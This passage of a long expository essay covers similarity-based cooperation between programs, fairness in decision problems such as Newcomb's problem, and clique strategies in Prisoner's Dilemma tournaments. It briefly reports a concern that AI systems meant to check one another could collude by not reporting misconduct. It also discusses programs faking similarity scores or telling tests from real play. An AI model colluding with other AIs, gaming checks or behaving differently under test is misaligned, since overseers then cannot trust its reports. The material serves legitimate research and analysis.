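- The column player's program still cooperates up to 1. It defects if its error exceeds 1 − e, which happens with probability e.
- The row player's program cooperates only up to 1 − e. It defects if its error exceeds 1 − 2e, which happens with probability 2e.

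The lower threshold affects the row player's program twice, because it makes the test stricter and also widens the gap. Only the wider gap affects the column player's program. The row player keeps 1 whenever their own program defects and receives G whenever the other program cooperates, so they earn

2e + G(1 − e) = G + (2 − G)e.

Lowering the threshold therefore raises the row player's payoff if G is below 2, leaves it unchanged if G is 2, and lowers it if G is above 2. With e = 0.1, the payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.55 if G is 1.5, stays at 2 if G is 2, and falls from 3 to 2.9 if G is 3.

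Larger cuts don't help when G is at least 2. Once e reaches one half, the row player's program always defects, so cutting further only reduces the other player's cooperation. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because the row player's program already always cooperates and the gap between the thresholds makes the other program defect more. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore an equilibrium whenever G is at least 2.

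Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium for any G above 1, because a player that changes its file at all loses all of the other player's cooperation. With a gradual similarity score, a small change loses only a little of that cooperation, so cooperation has to be worth more to be an equilibrium.

In return, small mismatches do less damage. Suppose G is 3, and the players choose thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4. The first program cooperates a quarter of the time and the second cooperates half of the time, so the first player earns 2.25 and the second earns 1.25. Two CliqueBots with different files would earn 1 each.

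The players still have to coordinate, because any shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium when G is at least 2. Each program cooperates half of the time if both players choose 1/2, and always defects if both choose 0 or less.

Full cooperation depends on the shape of the random error, not its size. If errors range up to 10, players can restore full cooperation by raising their thresholds to 10. If errors have no upper limit, no pair of thresholds gives full cooperation in equilibrium. With bell-shaped errors and G = 2, both players must use the same threshold, and it can't be higher than the most common error, so each program cooperates at most half of the time.

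### Which outcomes a score can support

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two-player games of this kind, with the same condition as Tennenholtz's. An outcome in which the players choose their moves independently can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference if and only if it gives each player at least their threat point.

The theorem assumes that the players may submit any threshold policy and that the designer may pick a different measure for each outcome. A measure with no random error and only two values, 0 and 1, is enough. In the proof, each player's policy plays its part in the agreed outcome if the measure is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. The measure is 0 only when the players submit exactly these two policies, so a player who submits a different one triggers the punishment.

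This construction is in effect an exact identity check, like the file comparison behind Tennenholtz's theorem. The game's definition would even allow the similarity measure to be a number whose digits encode the other player's entire policy. The folk theorem therefore gives little reason to expect cooperation from a measure that people would recognize as similarity.

It also allows very unequal outcomes. With G = 2, one player can always cooperate while the other cooperates only two thirds of the time, which gives them payoffs of about 1.33 and 2.33. The proof supports this outcome with a measure that assigns a distance of 0 to these two different policies and a distance of 1 to two copies of the first policy.

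Oesterheld and colleagues rule out such results with a second theorem, which places three requirements on the measure:

- No policy seems closer to a given policy than an exact copy does.
- The measure treats both players and both policies alike.
- A player can make any move they like while appearing as different from the other player as the measure allows.

The game must also be symmetric, and each player's move must add a fixed amount to each payoff whatever the other player does. The Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs meets both conditions. Under these assumptions, the players earn the same in every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on, mainly because a player who earned less could usually do better by submitting a copy of the other player's policy.

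### What a bad measure allows

If the measure fails the third requirement, one player can bully the other. Suppose each player can do nothing, take (gain 1 while the other player loses 2) or punish (lose 1 while the other player loses 5). Two policies count as similar under the measure if they have any possible move in common. The row player submits a policy that takes from dissimilar opponents and punishes similar ones. If the column player takes, the policies share a move, so the row player punishes and the column player ends up with 1 − 5 = −4. The column player loses only 2 by doing nothing, so it does nothing and the row player takes.

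Errors that affect only one player also make payoffs unequal. Suppose two copies of a policy play each other, and 10 percent of the time the column player's copy receives a false reading of a large difference and defects against a cooperator. With G = 2, the column player earns 2.1 on average and the row player 1.8, so the player with worse information does better.

The similarity score must also depend on the policy itself, since defectors can copy a separate label, as with the green beard. If players choose a tag from 1 to 100 alongside their policies, both defect in every equilibrium. In simulations of evolving populations, tags have sometimes sustained cooperation for a while, because new cooperative tags keep appearing as defectors take over the old ones.

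### Training neural networks to use the score

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way when cooperating is a complicated task. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each move is a mathematical function with ten inputs and three outputs. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another full defection. A player's payoff rises when its own function moves closer to the defecting one, and rises five times as much when the other player's function moves the same distance closer to the cooperating one. Two perfect cooperators get −1 each, and two perfect defectors get −5 each.

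Each policy was a small network with about 9,000 weights. It received the ten inputs and the difference score, which was the average distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 test inputs, plus a random error. Training had two stages:

1. In pretraining, each network separately learned to do well against an exact copy of itself and against networks with random weights. The researchers call this "Cooperate against Copies and Defect against Random".
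2. The two networks then took turns. One adjusted its weights to raise its own payoff while the other stayed fixed, and then they switched roles, for 1,000 rounds.

As a baseline, the researchers ran the second stage alone, starting from random weights.

| | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs** | 28 | 26 |
| **Runs that ended in partial cooperation** | 26 | 0 |
| **Average payoff per player** | −2.77 | −5.26 |

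The average with pretraining is about 56 percent of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. Results varied a lot, and in one successful run a player got only −4.85. The two players' payoffs differed by 0.04 on average, which fits the theorem about equal payoffs. To test whether the networks had reached an equilibrium, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each network. In all but one of the successful runs, none of these changes raised the network's payoff.

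Networks without pretraining had no incentive to start cooperating. Cooperating with similar opponents raises a network's payoff only if the opponent does the same, and a network with random weights doesn't. Defection is therefore the best response, and it remains so once both networks defect.

Pretraining also had problems. The networks cooperated almost fully at the end of pretraining but quickly unlearned some of this cooperation in the second stage. Training against random networks also prepares a network poorly for a trained opponent that defects, so a pretrained network may cooperate with opponents that are too different from it. In many other games, policies that do well against random opponents do badly against competent ones.

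The researchers also tried a method called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which each network accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. They tested 128 combinations of settings, with five runs each. Only two combinations produced cooperation that survived a later round of ordinary training in at least three of the five runs. When they repeated those two combinations 20 times each, cooperation survived 13 and 12 times. Many runs were unstable, so the result could depend on when training stopped.

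These experiments show that small networks can learn to cooperate based on a similarity score if they are first trained toward such cooperation. The results give no reason to expect it to appear without that initial training.

### Beliefs about which program the opponent is

Duclaux and colleagues replace the single number with a belief that assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. By varying the accuracy of these beliefs, they can study every degree of transparency, from knowing nothing about the opponent to knowing its exact code.

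The main experiments use eight programs, including an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and the length-limited FairBot. Each program applies its usual test to every candidate opponent in its belief and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called its caution. For example, if FairBot's belief puts 70 percent on programs that it can prove will cooperate, it cooperates if its caution is 0.6 and defects if its caution is 0.8. FairBot can be exploited in this setting, because the real opponent may be one of the other 30 percent.

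Programs closer to the real opponent get a higher probability. Duclaux and colleagues measure closeness in two ways. The behavioral distance is the number of opponents against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic distance is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code structure into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.5 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three.

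The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium:

| Caution | Behavioral distance | Syntactic distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information before they cooperate. Comparing code requires less transparency than the other distance measure when programs are not very cautious, but more when they are very cautious.

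Mutual defection is also an equilibrium at every level of transparency. To see which equilibrium a population would reach, Duclaux and colleagues use replicator dynamics, a model in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. At or above the thresholds in the table, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges when the behavioral distance was used. In those ranges, the mix of programs kept cycling, and both players cooperated in about 20 percent of games.

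These results depend on how the programs use their beliefs. The real opponent is always the most likely candidate, because its distance from itself is zero and every other program in the library is farther away. A program that acted only on its best guess would always identify its opponent correctly, even at very low transparency.

To cooperate with two of the eight programs, FairBot must prove that another proof search fails. The results above also assume that this proof is too long for FairBot to find, but how long it must be is an open mathematical question. If it is short enough to find, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. At higher caution levels, however, full cooperation is also an equilibrium in separate ranges of low transparency, so there is no single transparency threshold.

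### Programs that punish one exact file

At full transparency, all 1,000 simulated starting populations reached full cooperation. The share fell to 97.5 percent when Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", programs that each cooperate with every program except one, which they identify by its exact code. In these experiments, a lone defector earns 3, a lone cooperator gets −1, and mutual defection gives both players 0. One troll targets FairBot. An unconditional defector earns 3 against this troll, while FairBot earns 0 because the troll defects against it.

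It returned to 100 percent after the researchers added two more programs. One of them makes the same moves as FairBot against all eight original programs but has different code, so the troll doesn't recognize it as FairBot and cooperates with it. Here, a penalty tied to a program's exact code slowed the spread of cooperation in a few populations, and a program with nearly the same behavior was enough to get around it.

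Duclaux and colleagues think cooperation between programs is sometimes undesirable. They focus on AI systems meant to check one another, which could cooperate by agreeing not to report misconduct. On that view, a designer might want to limit what such systems can learn about each other.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code defines the axioms, the programs and proof length, and proves the length-limited version of Löb's theorem that FairBot's cooperation with itself depends on. It settles 69 of the 78 pairings in a library of twelve programs and proves how the other nine depend on the open question about proof lengths. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Lean checks the moves behind the payoff tables, but the population results come from ordinary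 simulations.

One of the proofs solves a problem that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell posed in 2022. They asked what happens when FairBot meets a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long proof about the swapped programs, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector when it can read its opponent's code, FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

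### Who would compute a score, and who would believe it

The theorems assume that a credible similarity score already exists. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator who wants the players to cooperate could provide it, or that agents might see that the same code base produced both of their policies.

Kundu and colleagues give similarity scores to language models and compare two ways of producing them. An outsider can apply a fixed formula, such as the share of questions that two models answer the same way, or each model can read the other's answers and reasoning and judge their similarity itself. The models' judgments depended much more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. On a set of very hard exam questions, the models rated themselves as far more alike than their answers were.

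An outsider's score is only useful if the players can't manipulate it. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who sometimes succeed in faking a difference of zero. In the threshold example, suppose only the row player can do this, and succeeds with probability m. If the row player lowers their threshold by e, their program still defects 2e more often, but the other program now defects only (1 − m)e more often. Cooperation therefore holds only if

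G(1 − m) ≥ 2.

With G = 3, cooperation breaks down once the row player can fake the similarity score more than a third of the time. With G = 2, it breaks down if there is any chance of faking. Kundu and colleagues warn against using scores that nobody can verify.

Even an honest similarity score can miss differences that affect play. Duclaux and colleagues prove that transparency makes no difference if both players have "undetectable deviations", meaning that each can swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move they choose. Leaving aside equilibria in which players choose their programs at random, the only possible outcomes are then those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

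A score based on test questions is open to this problem if the program can distinguish the real game from a test. The neural network experiments largely avoided it by using the same 50 points for the score and the payoffs, which would rarely be possible outside a laboratory.

### Whether a similarity score is fair

A score that compares source text violates behavior-only fairness, because the comment that distinguishes A from B can change their payoffs. Comparing code structure instead ignores comments and spacing, but it still treats two programs as different if they sort the same list by different methods.

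A score that compares only outputs satisfies behavior-only fairness. Two functionally equivalent programs give the same answers to any test, so they get the same score against any third program, apart from random error. Agents with different policies may get different scores even if they would make the same move in the game itself. Behavior-only fairness permits this because it lets a payoff depend on the whole policy.

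Comparing outputs on a test gives a fairer similarity score than comparing files, but the score is harder to make reliable because the test can miss a harmful change that a file comparison would catch.

Scores that take a model's written reasoning into account, as some of Kundu and colleagues' do, are harder to classify. If the reasoning counts as output, the score compares behavior. If it counts as part of how the model reaches its choice, two models that always choose alike can earn different amounts because they reason differently, as under the alphabet rule.

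## Whether rewarding a particular program makes a decision problem unfair

Decision theorists arrived at behavior-only fairness through an argument about money. A decision theory is a rule for choosing between acts, and one obvious way to compare two theories is to see whose followers end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, followers of two well-known theories end up with very different sums.

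An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and has left it empty otherwise. Agents who take only the opaque box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while those who take both average $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

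Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause, so in Newcomb's problem it recommends taking both boxes. The choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both always adds $1,000. The theory's defenders explain their smaller winnings by saying that the predictor rewards irrational people.

That defense starts from the true premise that, for any decision theory, somebody can invent a problem that pays only the users of a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) conclude in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that earning the most in every circumstance is not a realistic standard for a decision theory. Anyone who wants to compare theories by their winnings therefore has to limit which problems count.

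### Three ways to draw the limit

While developing timeless decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a fair problem may depend on the choices an agent makes or would make in it, but on nothing else about the agent. The theory tells agents to choose as if they were determining the result of their reasoning everywhere it occurs, including in a predictor's model of them. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, whatever the agent's reasons.

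A stricter condition for fairness allows payoffs to depend only on acts the agent has already performed. Newcomb's problem is unfair under this condition, because the predictor fills the box before the agent acts. Yudkowsky argued that no theory can beat causal decision theory on the problems that meet the condition.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, kept the wider limit for functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. They informally call a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs about it and the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff is its behavior in that problem. They knew of no fair problem in which functional decision theory loses to a rival. Their definition excludes a problem in which a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that payment depends on behavior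 in a different problem.

Behavior-only fairness is looser still, since it lets a payoff depend on the agent's whole policy. To state it formally, let π(p) be the policy of program p, and let U(p) be the payoff that p can expect in a given problem. The problem is fair if, for every pair of programs p and q,

π(p) = π(q) implies U(p) = U(q).

In other words, every program's payoff depends only on its policy, so U(p) = f(π(p)) for a single function f. The condition concerns expected payoffs, because two programs with the same policy can still receive different payoffs by chance.

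| Who gets the money | Only past acts may matter | Only behavior in this problem may matter | The whole policy may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who picks up a $10 bill | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Anyone who, according to a predictor, will take one box | Unfair | Fair | Fair |
| Anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem | Unfair | Unfair | Fair |
| Anyone who doesn't use timeless decision theory | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |
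| Only an exact copy of one file | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair |

Playing against CliqueBot belongs in the last row. If a program looks up its own text, adding a comment to its matching file cuts its payoff from 2 to 1. That drop doesn't prove the problem unfair, because the edited program accepts a different file and so has a different policy.

Howard's version clearly violates fairness, because adding a comment only to its instructions cuts its payoff against the original from 2 to 0 without changing its policy.

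### Problems in which payoffs depend on policy

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues define a class of problems that fits this condition. In a standard model of sequential choice, the current state and the agent's act determine the chances of each next state and reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, those chances can also depend directly on the agent's policy, which is the probability that it takes each act in each state.

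Their everyday example is a self-driving car. On a single day, careful driving prevents accidents and makes the journey slightly longer. But once other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they may cut these cars off more often. The journey then takes even longer because of the car's general policy, whatever it does at a particular junction.

They also give a version of Newcomb's problem with smaller payoffs. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p. The predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability, and a full box is worth 10. Taking both boxes adds 5. The expected payoffs are:

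- taking one box: 10p
- taking both boxes: 10p + 5
- the policy as a whole: 10p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 5p

For any fixed policy, taking both boxes pays 5 more. But the policy with the highest payoff is p = 1, where the agent always takes one box and gets 10, compared with 5 for an agent that always takes both.

The reward rule takes the policy as an input but not the source code, so two programs with the same policy always face the same chances. Including CliqueBot would require adding the program's text as an input. The environment may still read the code to find out what an agent will do. Bell and colleagues note that exact probabilities may be hard to extract from source code, but that the environment can estimate them by running the program many times.

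This class also allows the predictor in Nozick's original problem to leave the opaque box empty for anyone who decides by tossing a coin, which might look unfair. If a policy includes probabilities, someone who tosses a coin has a different policy from someone who always takes one box, even when both make the same choice.

Fair payoffs don't guarantee that an agent will learn to do well. Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the reward of each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the policy converges, every act the learner still takes must be the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, always taking both boxes is the only policy that meets this requirement. The learner can therefore converge only to that policy, which earns 5, even though another policy earns 10.

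### Naming a theory and simulating it

The problem Discrimination is plainly unfair. Omega, a stock character who can inspect or simulate agents perfectly, always puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It leaves an opaque box empty if the agent uses timeless decision theory and puts $1,000,000 in it otherwise. The agent's choice doesn't affect the contents, so every sensible agent takes both boxes. Those that use timeless decision theory leave with $1,000, and the others leave with $1,001,000 for the same behavior.

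A pseudonymous forum user devised a subtler problem. Before the real agent arrives, Omega simulates an agent who uses timeless decision theory and faces this same problem. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box, and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes both. The real agent then chooses using any decision theory, and Omega never checks which one.

Users of timeless decision theory reason that the simulated agent will choose as they do, so they take one box and get $1,000,000. Users of causal decision theory can work out that the simulated agent took one box, so they take both and get $1,001,000. The gap is much larger if the transparent box holds $900,000. Users of timeless decision theory still take only the opaque box, because they expect $900,000 from taking both. They get $1,000,000, while users of causal decision theory get $1,900,000.

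This problem satisfies behavior-only fairness. The boxes hold the same contents for everyone, and anyone who takes one box gets the same amount, whatever their reasons. Adding a comment to an agent's code doesn't change its payoff, because the edited program makes the same choice. But in Discrimination, an edit that hid the agent's theory from Omega would be worth $1,000,000.

In another version, there are ten boxes and the agent may take one. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the box that a user of timeless decision theory is least likely to take, choosing the lowest number in a tie. Such a user can do no better than pick at random, which gives a 10 percent chance of winning and $100,000 on average. All ten boxes are then tied, so the money is in box 1, and everyone else can work this out and take it.

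Users of timeless decision theory could improve their chances by making their programs differ. Suppose half of them have a mark in their code that makes them take box 1, and the other half have one that makes them take box 2. Omega puts the money in box 2 if it simulates the first kind and in box 1 if it simulates the second. A user wins whenever Omega has simulated the other kind, so the average payoff rises to $500,000. The marks change what the programs do, so the payoffs still depend only on behavior.

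### Skalse's counterexample to every theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) shows a simple way to build such a problem against any theory X. The agent must take either a transparent box holding $1,000 or an opaque box. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it, and holds $2,000 if X forbids taking it. The agent knows all this.

| What X permits | Opaque box | A follower of X gets | Someone else could get |
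|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, a rival theory that recommends the opposite box earns $1,000 more. The result in the last row is weaker. A follower of X who takes the opaque box with probability p earns $1,000 × (1 − p) on average, so a follower who never takes it does as well as anyone can. But following X doesn't guarantee doing as well as others, because X also permits taking the opaque box.

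If X's defenders add a rule that its followers must take the transparent box in this problem, they create a new theory, and the recipe produces a new problem for it, with $2,000 in the box that the new theory forbids.

Skalse seems to make a slip in one remark about random choice. The remark says that if a theory permits either box and allows its followers to take the opaque one with certainty, the opaque box would contain $2,000. By the rules of the problem, it would be empty. The argument doesn't need this remark, and correcting it only makes the case worse for X.

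The recipe assumes that X always permits at least one act and that someone can compute what X permits. Skalse argues that the second assumption is safe, because an agent who couldn't compute this couldn't follow X. If what X permits depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the problem can specify those beliefs too.

Skalse considers three replies to the argument. One is that the problem is unfair, but it is hard to find a principle that excludes it. The payoff depends only on which box the agent takes, and whoever sets up the boxes need not know which theory the agent uses. Defenders of causal decision theory sometimes say that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem were offered better options. That defence doesn't apply here, because everyone finds the same boxes.

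Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar difficulty, a game that punishes anyone who acts like a copy of Fiona, their name for an agent who follows functional decision theory. They suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with a rival's result in a matching game that punishes the rival. In Skalse's problem, this comparison would favor no theory, since none can earn its followers more than $1,000 in the version built against it. But Yudkowsky and Soares admit they don't know how to find the matching game in general.

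Another answer is that followers of different theories face different problems, even when the boxes in front of them are identical. Agents who know their own theory can predict their own choices, so they hold different beliefs about how their act relates to the contents of the box. Skalse points out that this answer would also disqualify Newcomb's problem whenever the agents can predict themselves, because they would then have different beliefs about the opaque box before choosing.

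The remaining answer is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, even though others earn more. If X recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing. But the rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 hasn't made a mistake either. The right act would then depend on which theory a person follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that X's followers and the rival face different problems.

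The counterexample shows that no single theory guarantees its followers the best result in every problem that meets the fairness condition. Excluding payments for particular programs is therefore not enough to make one theory best overall. Fair problems can still have a best act, since someone who knows what X permits can always find the better box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer get around this by looking for agents who lose money when they could have walked away. In their example, a seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. The chosen box therefore contains money only a quarter of the time, and the buyer loses 25 cents on average:

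0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

Causal decision theory nevertheless recommends buying. The seller must have filled at least one box, so before choosing, the buyer must think at least one has a 50 percent or better chance of containing money. That box seems worth at least $1.50. In Discrimination, users of timeless decision theory get less than others, but they never pay to take a losing bet. This standard can therefore identify a bad choice without a general definition of fairness.

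### The case for leaving out identity-keyed problems

The blog post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that problems like Discrimination cancel each other out. For every problem that pays $1,000,000 only to users of causal decision theory, there is another that pays it only to users of functional decision theory. Suppose these two problems get weights c and f in a total score, and Newcomb's problem gets weight n. With a perfect predictor, functional decision theory earns $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem and causal decision theory earns $1,000. The first theory's lead in the total score is then

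$999,000n + $1,000,000(f − c).

If c equals f, the last term disappears and Newcomb's problem alone decides the comparison.

Another, simpler reason to leave such problems out is that a low payoff in them need not be evidence of a bad choice. In Discrimination, an agent that uses timeless decision theory and takes both boxes gets $1,000, the most it could have got from any choice.

The cancellation argument depends on giving both problems the same weight, which is reasonable if nobody knows which program a counterpart favors. A programmer who thinks the counterpart is equally likely to hold the file with the comment or the one without it has no reason to prefer either file. Once the programmer knows which file the counterpart holds, the two problems no longer deserve equal weight.

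Critics also doubt that theorists can define fairness neutrally. The philosopher Schwarz raises this problem in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post presenting a referee report on an earlier draft by Yudkowsky and Soares. Schwarz points out that defenders of causal decision theory would call Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz thinks the reading of "fair" that favors functional decision theory is tailored to it. One reader of the post likewise objects that Newcomb's predictor punishes people for taking the more useful option.

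These objections weaken the claim that functional decision theory wins on all fair problems. They give less support to the view that problems like Discrimination are fair, because a definition strict enough to exclude Newcomb's problem also excludes those problems.

### The case for counting them

An engineer building an agent may care more about the agent's payoffs than about which theory is right. Schwarz imagines a world in which someone punishes users of functional decision theory by giving them only bad options. In that world, an engineer would be wise not to build an agent that uses the theory, however well it does elsewhere.

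How much this matters depends on how often agents meet such checks. Suppose one program averages 2 points in ordinary games and another averages 1.5. In a share s of all games, the counterpart checks for the second program's exact file, so the second program earns 2 and the first earns 1. Over all games, the first program averages

2(1 − s) + s = 2 − s,

and the second averages

1.5(1 − s) + 2s = 1.5 + 0.5s.

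The second program does better if more than a third of games involve the check. How often real payoffs depend on such a check is an empirical question.

Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a person could think it right to take one box in Newcomb's problem and still use causal decision theory, because they will almost certainly never face the problem. Someone who dismisses Newcomb's problem because it is rare should, by the same reasoning, take identity checks seriously if they are common.

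Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, defend the study of rare cases because they want a formal account of what makes a decision the best one available. For that purpose, even a rare problem is useful if it reveals a flaw in how an agent chooses. An identity check may reveal no such flaw, even if such checks are common. It gives engineers a reason to submit a different file, but it doesn't show what an agent already running a file that fails the check should do differently.

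### Treating the program as the act

If someone chooses which program to submit, that choice is an act, so a payoff that depends on the program depends on what the programmer did. Against CliqueBot, two programmers who submit the same file earn the same amount, even if one chose it after careful thought and the other by luck. A programmer who submits the file with an extra comment has acted differently, so a different payoff is no longer unfair. The same reasoning applies to Tennenholtz's program equilibria, where the players choose programs.

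Even under the same theory, the best program to choose may not be the one that performs the best act. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, causal decision theory recommends that the agent rewrite its program to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and both will earn 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it recommends that each defect, because neither can now affect the other. The agent's preferences haven't changed, but it can no longer choose both programs at once.

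If the programmer makes the choice, Discrimination is fair too, since an engineer who knows about Omega can build an agent that uses another theory. The fairness condition then excludes little when used to compare theories. Such a comparison shows which program would get the highest payoff in a given environment, but not whether that program reasons well.

The move also assumes that somebody is free to choose the file, but a program that is already running may be unable to change its own code. Unfairness could also return at the level of the programmers' choice. If a counterpart rewarded one company for a file but refused to reward another for an identical one, their programmers would get different payoffs for the same act.

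Developers choose which file to release, so it is probably right to treat the program as the act when analyzing their decision, and the frequency of identity checks should affect their choice. The argument for leaving such checks out still holds when judging how a running program chooses among the acts open to it.

### When identity stands in for behavior

Some counterparts check which program an agent is only because they don't know what it will do, while others care about the program's identity for its own sake. Only the first kind would reward a program with different code if someone showed that it had the same policy.

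Suppose a client gains $10 when a model does its job properly and loses $100 when it doesn't. The client has tested one file thoroughly and thinks it will work 99 percent of the time. An edited version might be just as good, but the client knows less about it and puts its chance of working at 90 percent. The expected values are

- tested file: 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $100 = $8.90
- edited file: 0.90 × $10 − 0.10 × $100 = −$1.00

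The client accepts the first and rejects the second. If someone then proves that the two files always behave alike, the edited file is also worth $8.90, and the client has no reason to reject it, because it checked identity only as a substitute for knowing how the file behaves.

Omega in Discrimination fails this test because it can already predict everything the agent will do, so more evidence about behavior would change nothing. A museum also values identity itself if it wants the original file of a historic program and would refuse a rewritten one that runs identically.

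Rewarding a particular program may make a decision problem partly unfair. Suppose a counterpart gives 2 points to its preferred file and none to an edited version, but would give the edited version 1.5 points after seeing a proof that both have the same policy. Then 1.5 points of the original gap come from the counterpart not knowing that the policies are the same, and the other 0.5 comes from its preference for the file itself.

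A program can have a requirement that its programmer doesn't care about. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and its code has no step for considering proofs, so no proof can change this. Its programmer may have wanted only a partner that would cooperate in return, and might gladly replace CliqueBot with one of the proof-searching programs of Barasz and colleagues.

A check that stands in for missing knowledge still violates behavior-only fairness until that knowledge is available. So does a predictor that reads some programs more accurately than others. Suppose two programs both always take one box in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about the first but only 60 percent of the time about the second, whose code is harder to follow. The first averages $990,000 and the second $600,000, although the predictor has no preference between them.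 Better evidence about the second program would close this gap, but it would not help a user of timeless decision theory in Discrimination.

The test has to count as behavior everything the program does that the counterpart cares about. Two programs may give the same final answers, but a client might still reject one because it runs slowly, uses too much memory or leaks data. The test is also hypothetical, since no general method can prove that two programs have the same policy. A counterpart that would accept such a proof may never receive one, and its payoffs may then look exactly like those of a counterpart that cares only about the file.

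## Tournaments in which programs recognized their own kind

Programmers have entered clique strategies in tournaments since at least 1988, when the computer scientist Wolfgang Slany submitted a group of cooperating programs, according to Slany and Kienreich's *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the iterated game, two programs play many rounds and can react to each other's earlier moves. They usually can't read each other's code, so members of a group have to recognize one another by how they play.

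### The Southampton teams of 2004

In 2004, organizers restaged the political scientist Robert Axelrod's two tournaments, both of which tit for tat had won. This time, moves could randomly go wrong in some games, and researchers could enter several programs. Slany and Kienreich count 223 entries. Researchers at the University of Southampton entered four teams of 28 programs each, just over half of the field.

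Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, explain how their teams worked. Each program began every game with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent did. Ordinary members used one sequence and the team's leader used another. After the opening:

- two ordinary members cooperated with each other
- an ordinary member cooperated with its leader while the leader defected
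- an ordinary member defected against everyone else
- the winning leader played tit for tat with everyone else

In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 5 and the other player 0. Over a game of about 200 rounds, a follower gave its leader about 1,000 points but gave an outsider who defected back only about 200. In the league without random errors, the winning leader scored 117,057 and the best program outside the group 100,611. With a difference of about 800 points per follower, about 21 followers account for that lead.

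Random errors made recognition harder. If each move has a 0.1 probability of error, two teammates with three-move openings recognize each other only if all six moves are correct, which has a probability of 0.9⁶ = 0.53. With seven-move openings, the probability falls to 0.23. But a short opening is easy to play by accident. The team uses two of the eight possible three-move openings, so a stranger who moves at random passes for a teammate a quarter of the time.

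The Southampton researchers solved this with an error-correcting code, a method engineers use to send messages over unreliable lines. Their 2004 teams used a Hamming code, which has 16 sequences of seven moves. Any two of these differ in at least three places, so a sequence with one wrong move is still closer to the intended one than to any other. A program can identify its opponent's sequence if at most one of the seven moves goes wrong:

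0.9⁷ + 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 0.85.

Both teammates have to succeed, which happens with probability 0.85² = 0.72. A random stranger now passes only 2 times in 16. In 2005 the researchers switched to a 15-move code that corrects up to three errors, which raised the chance of mutual recognition to 0.89. By then the organizers had limited each institution to 20 programs, but the Southampton leader again won the league that included random errors.

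Anyone who knew the opening moves could have copied them. A follower therefore kept checking the moves of an opponent it had recognized as another follower, and began to defect if that opponent did. This safeguard couldn't protect followers from a program that copied the leader's opening, because the leader was supposed to defect against them. The researchers relied instead on keeping the leader's sequence secret, which an outsider had little chance to learn because each program met each opponent only once.

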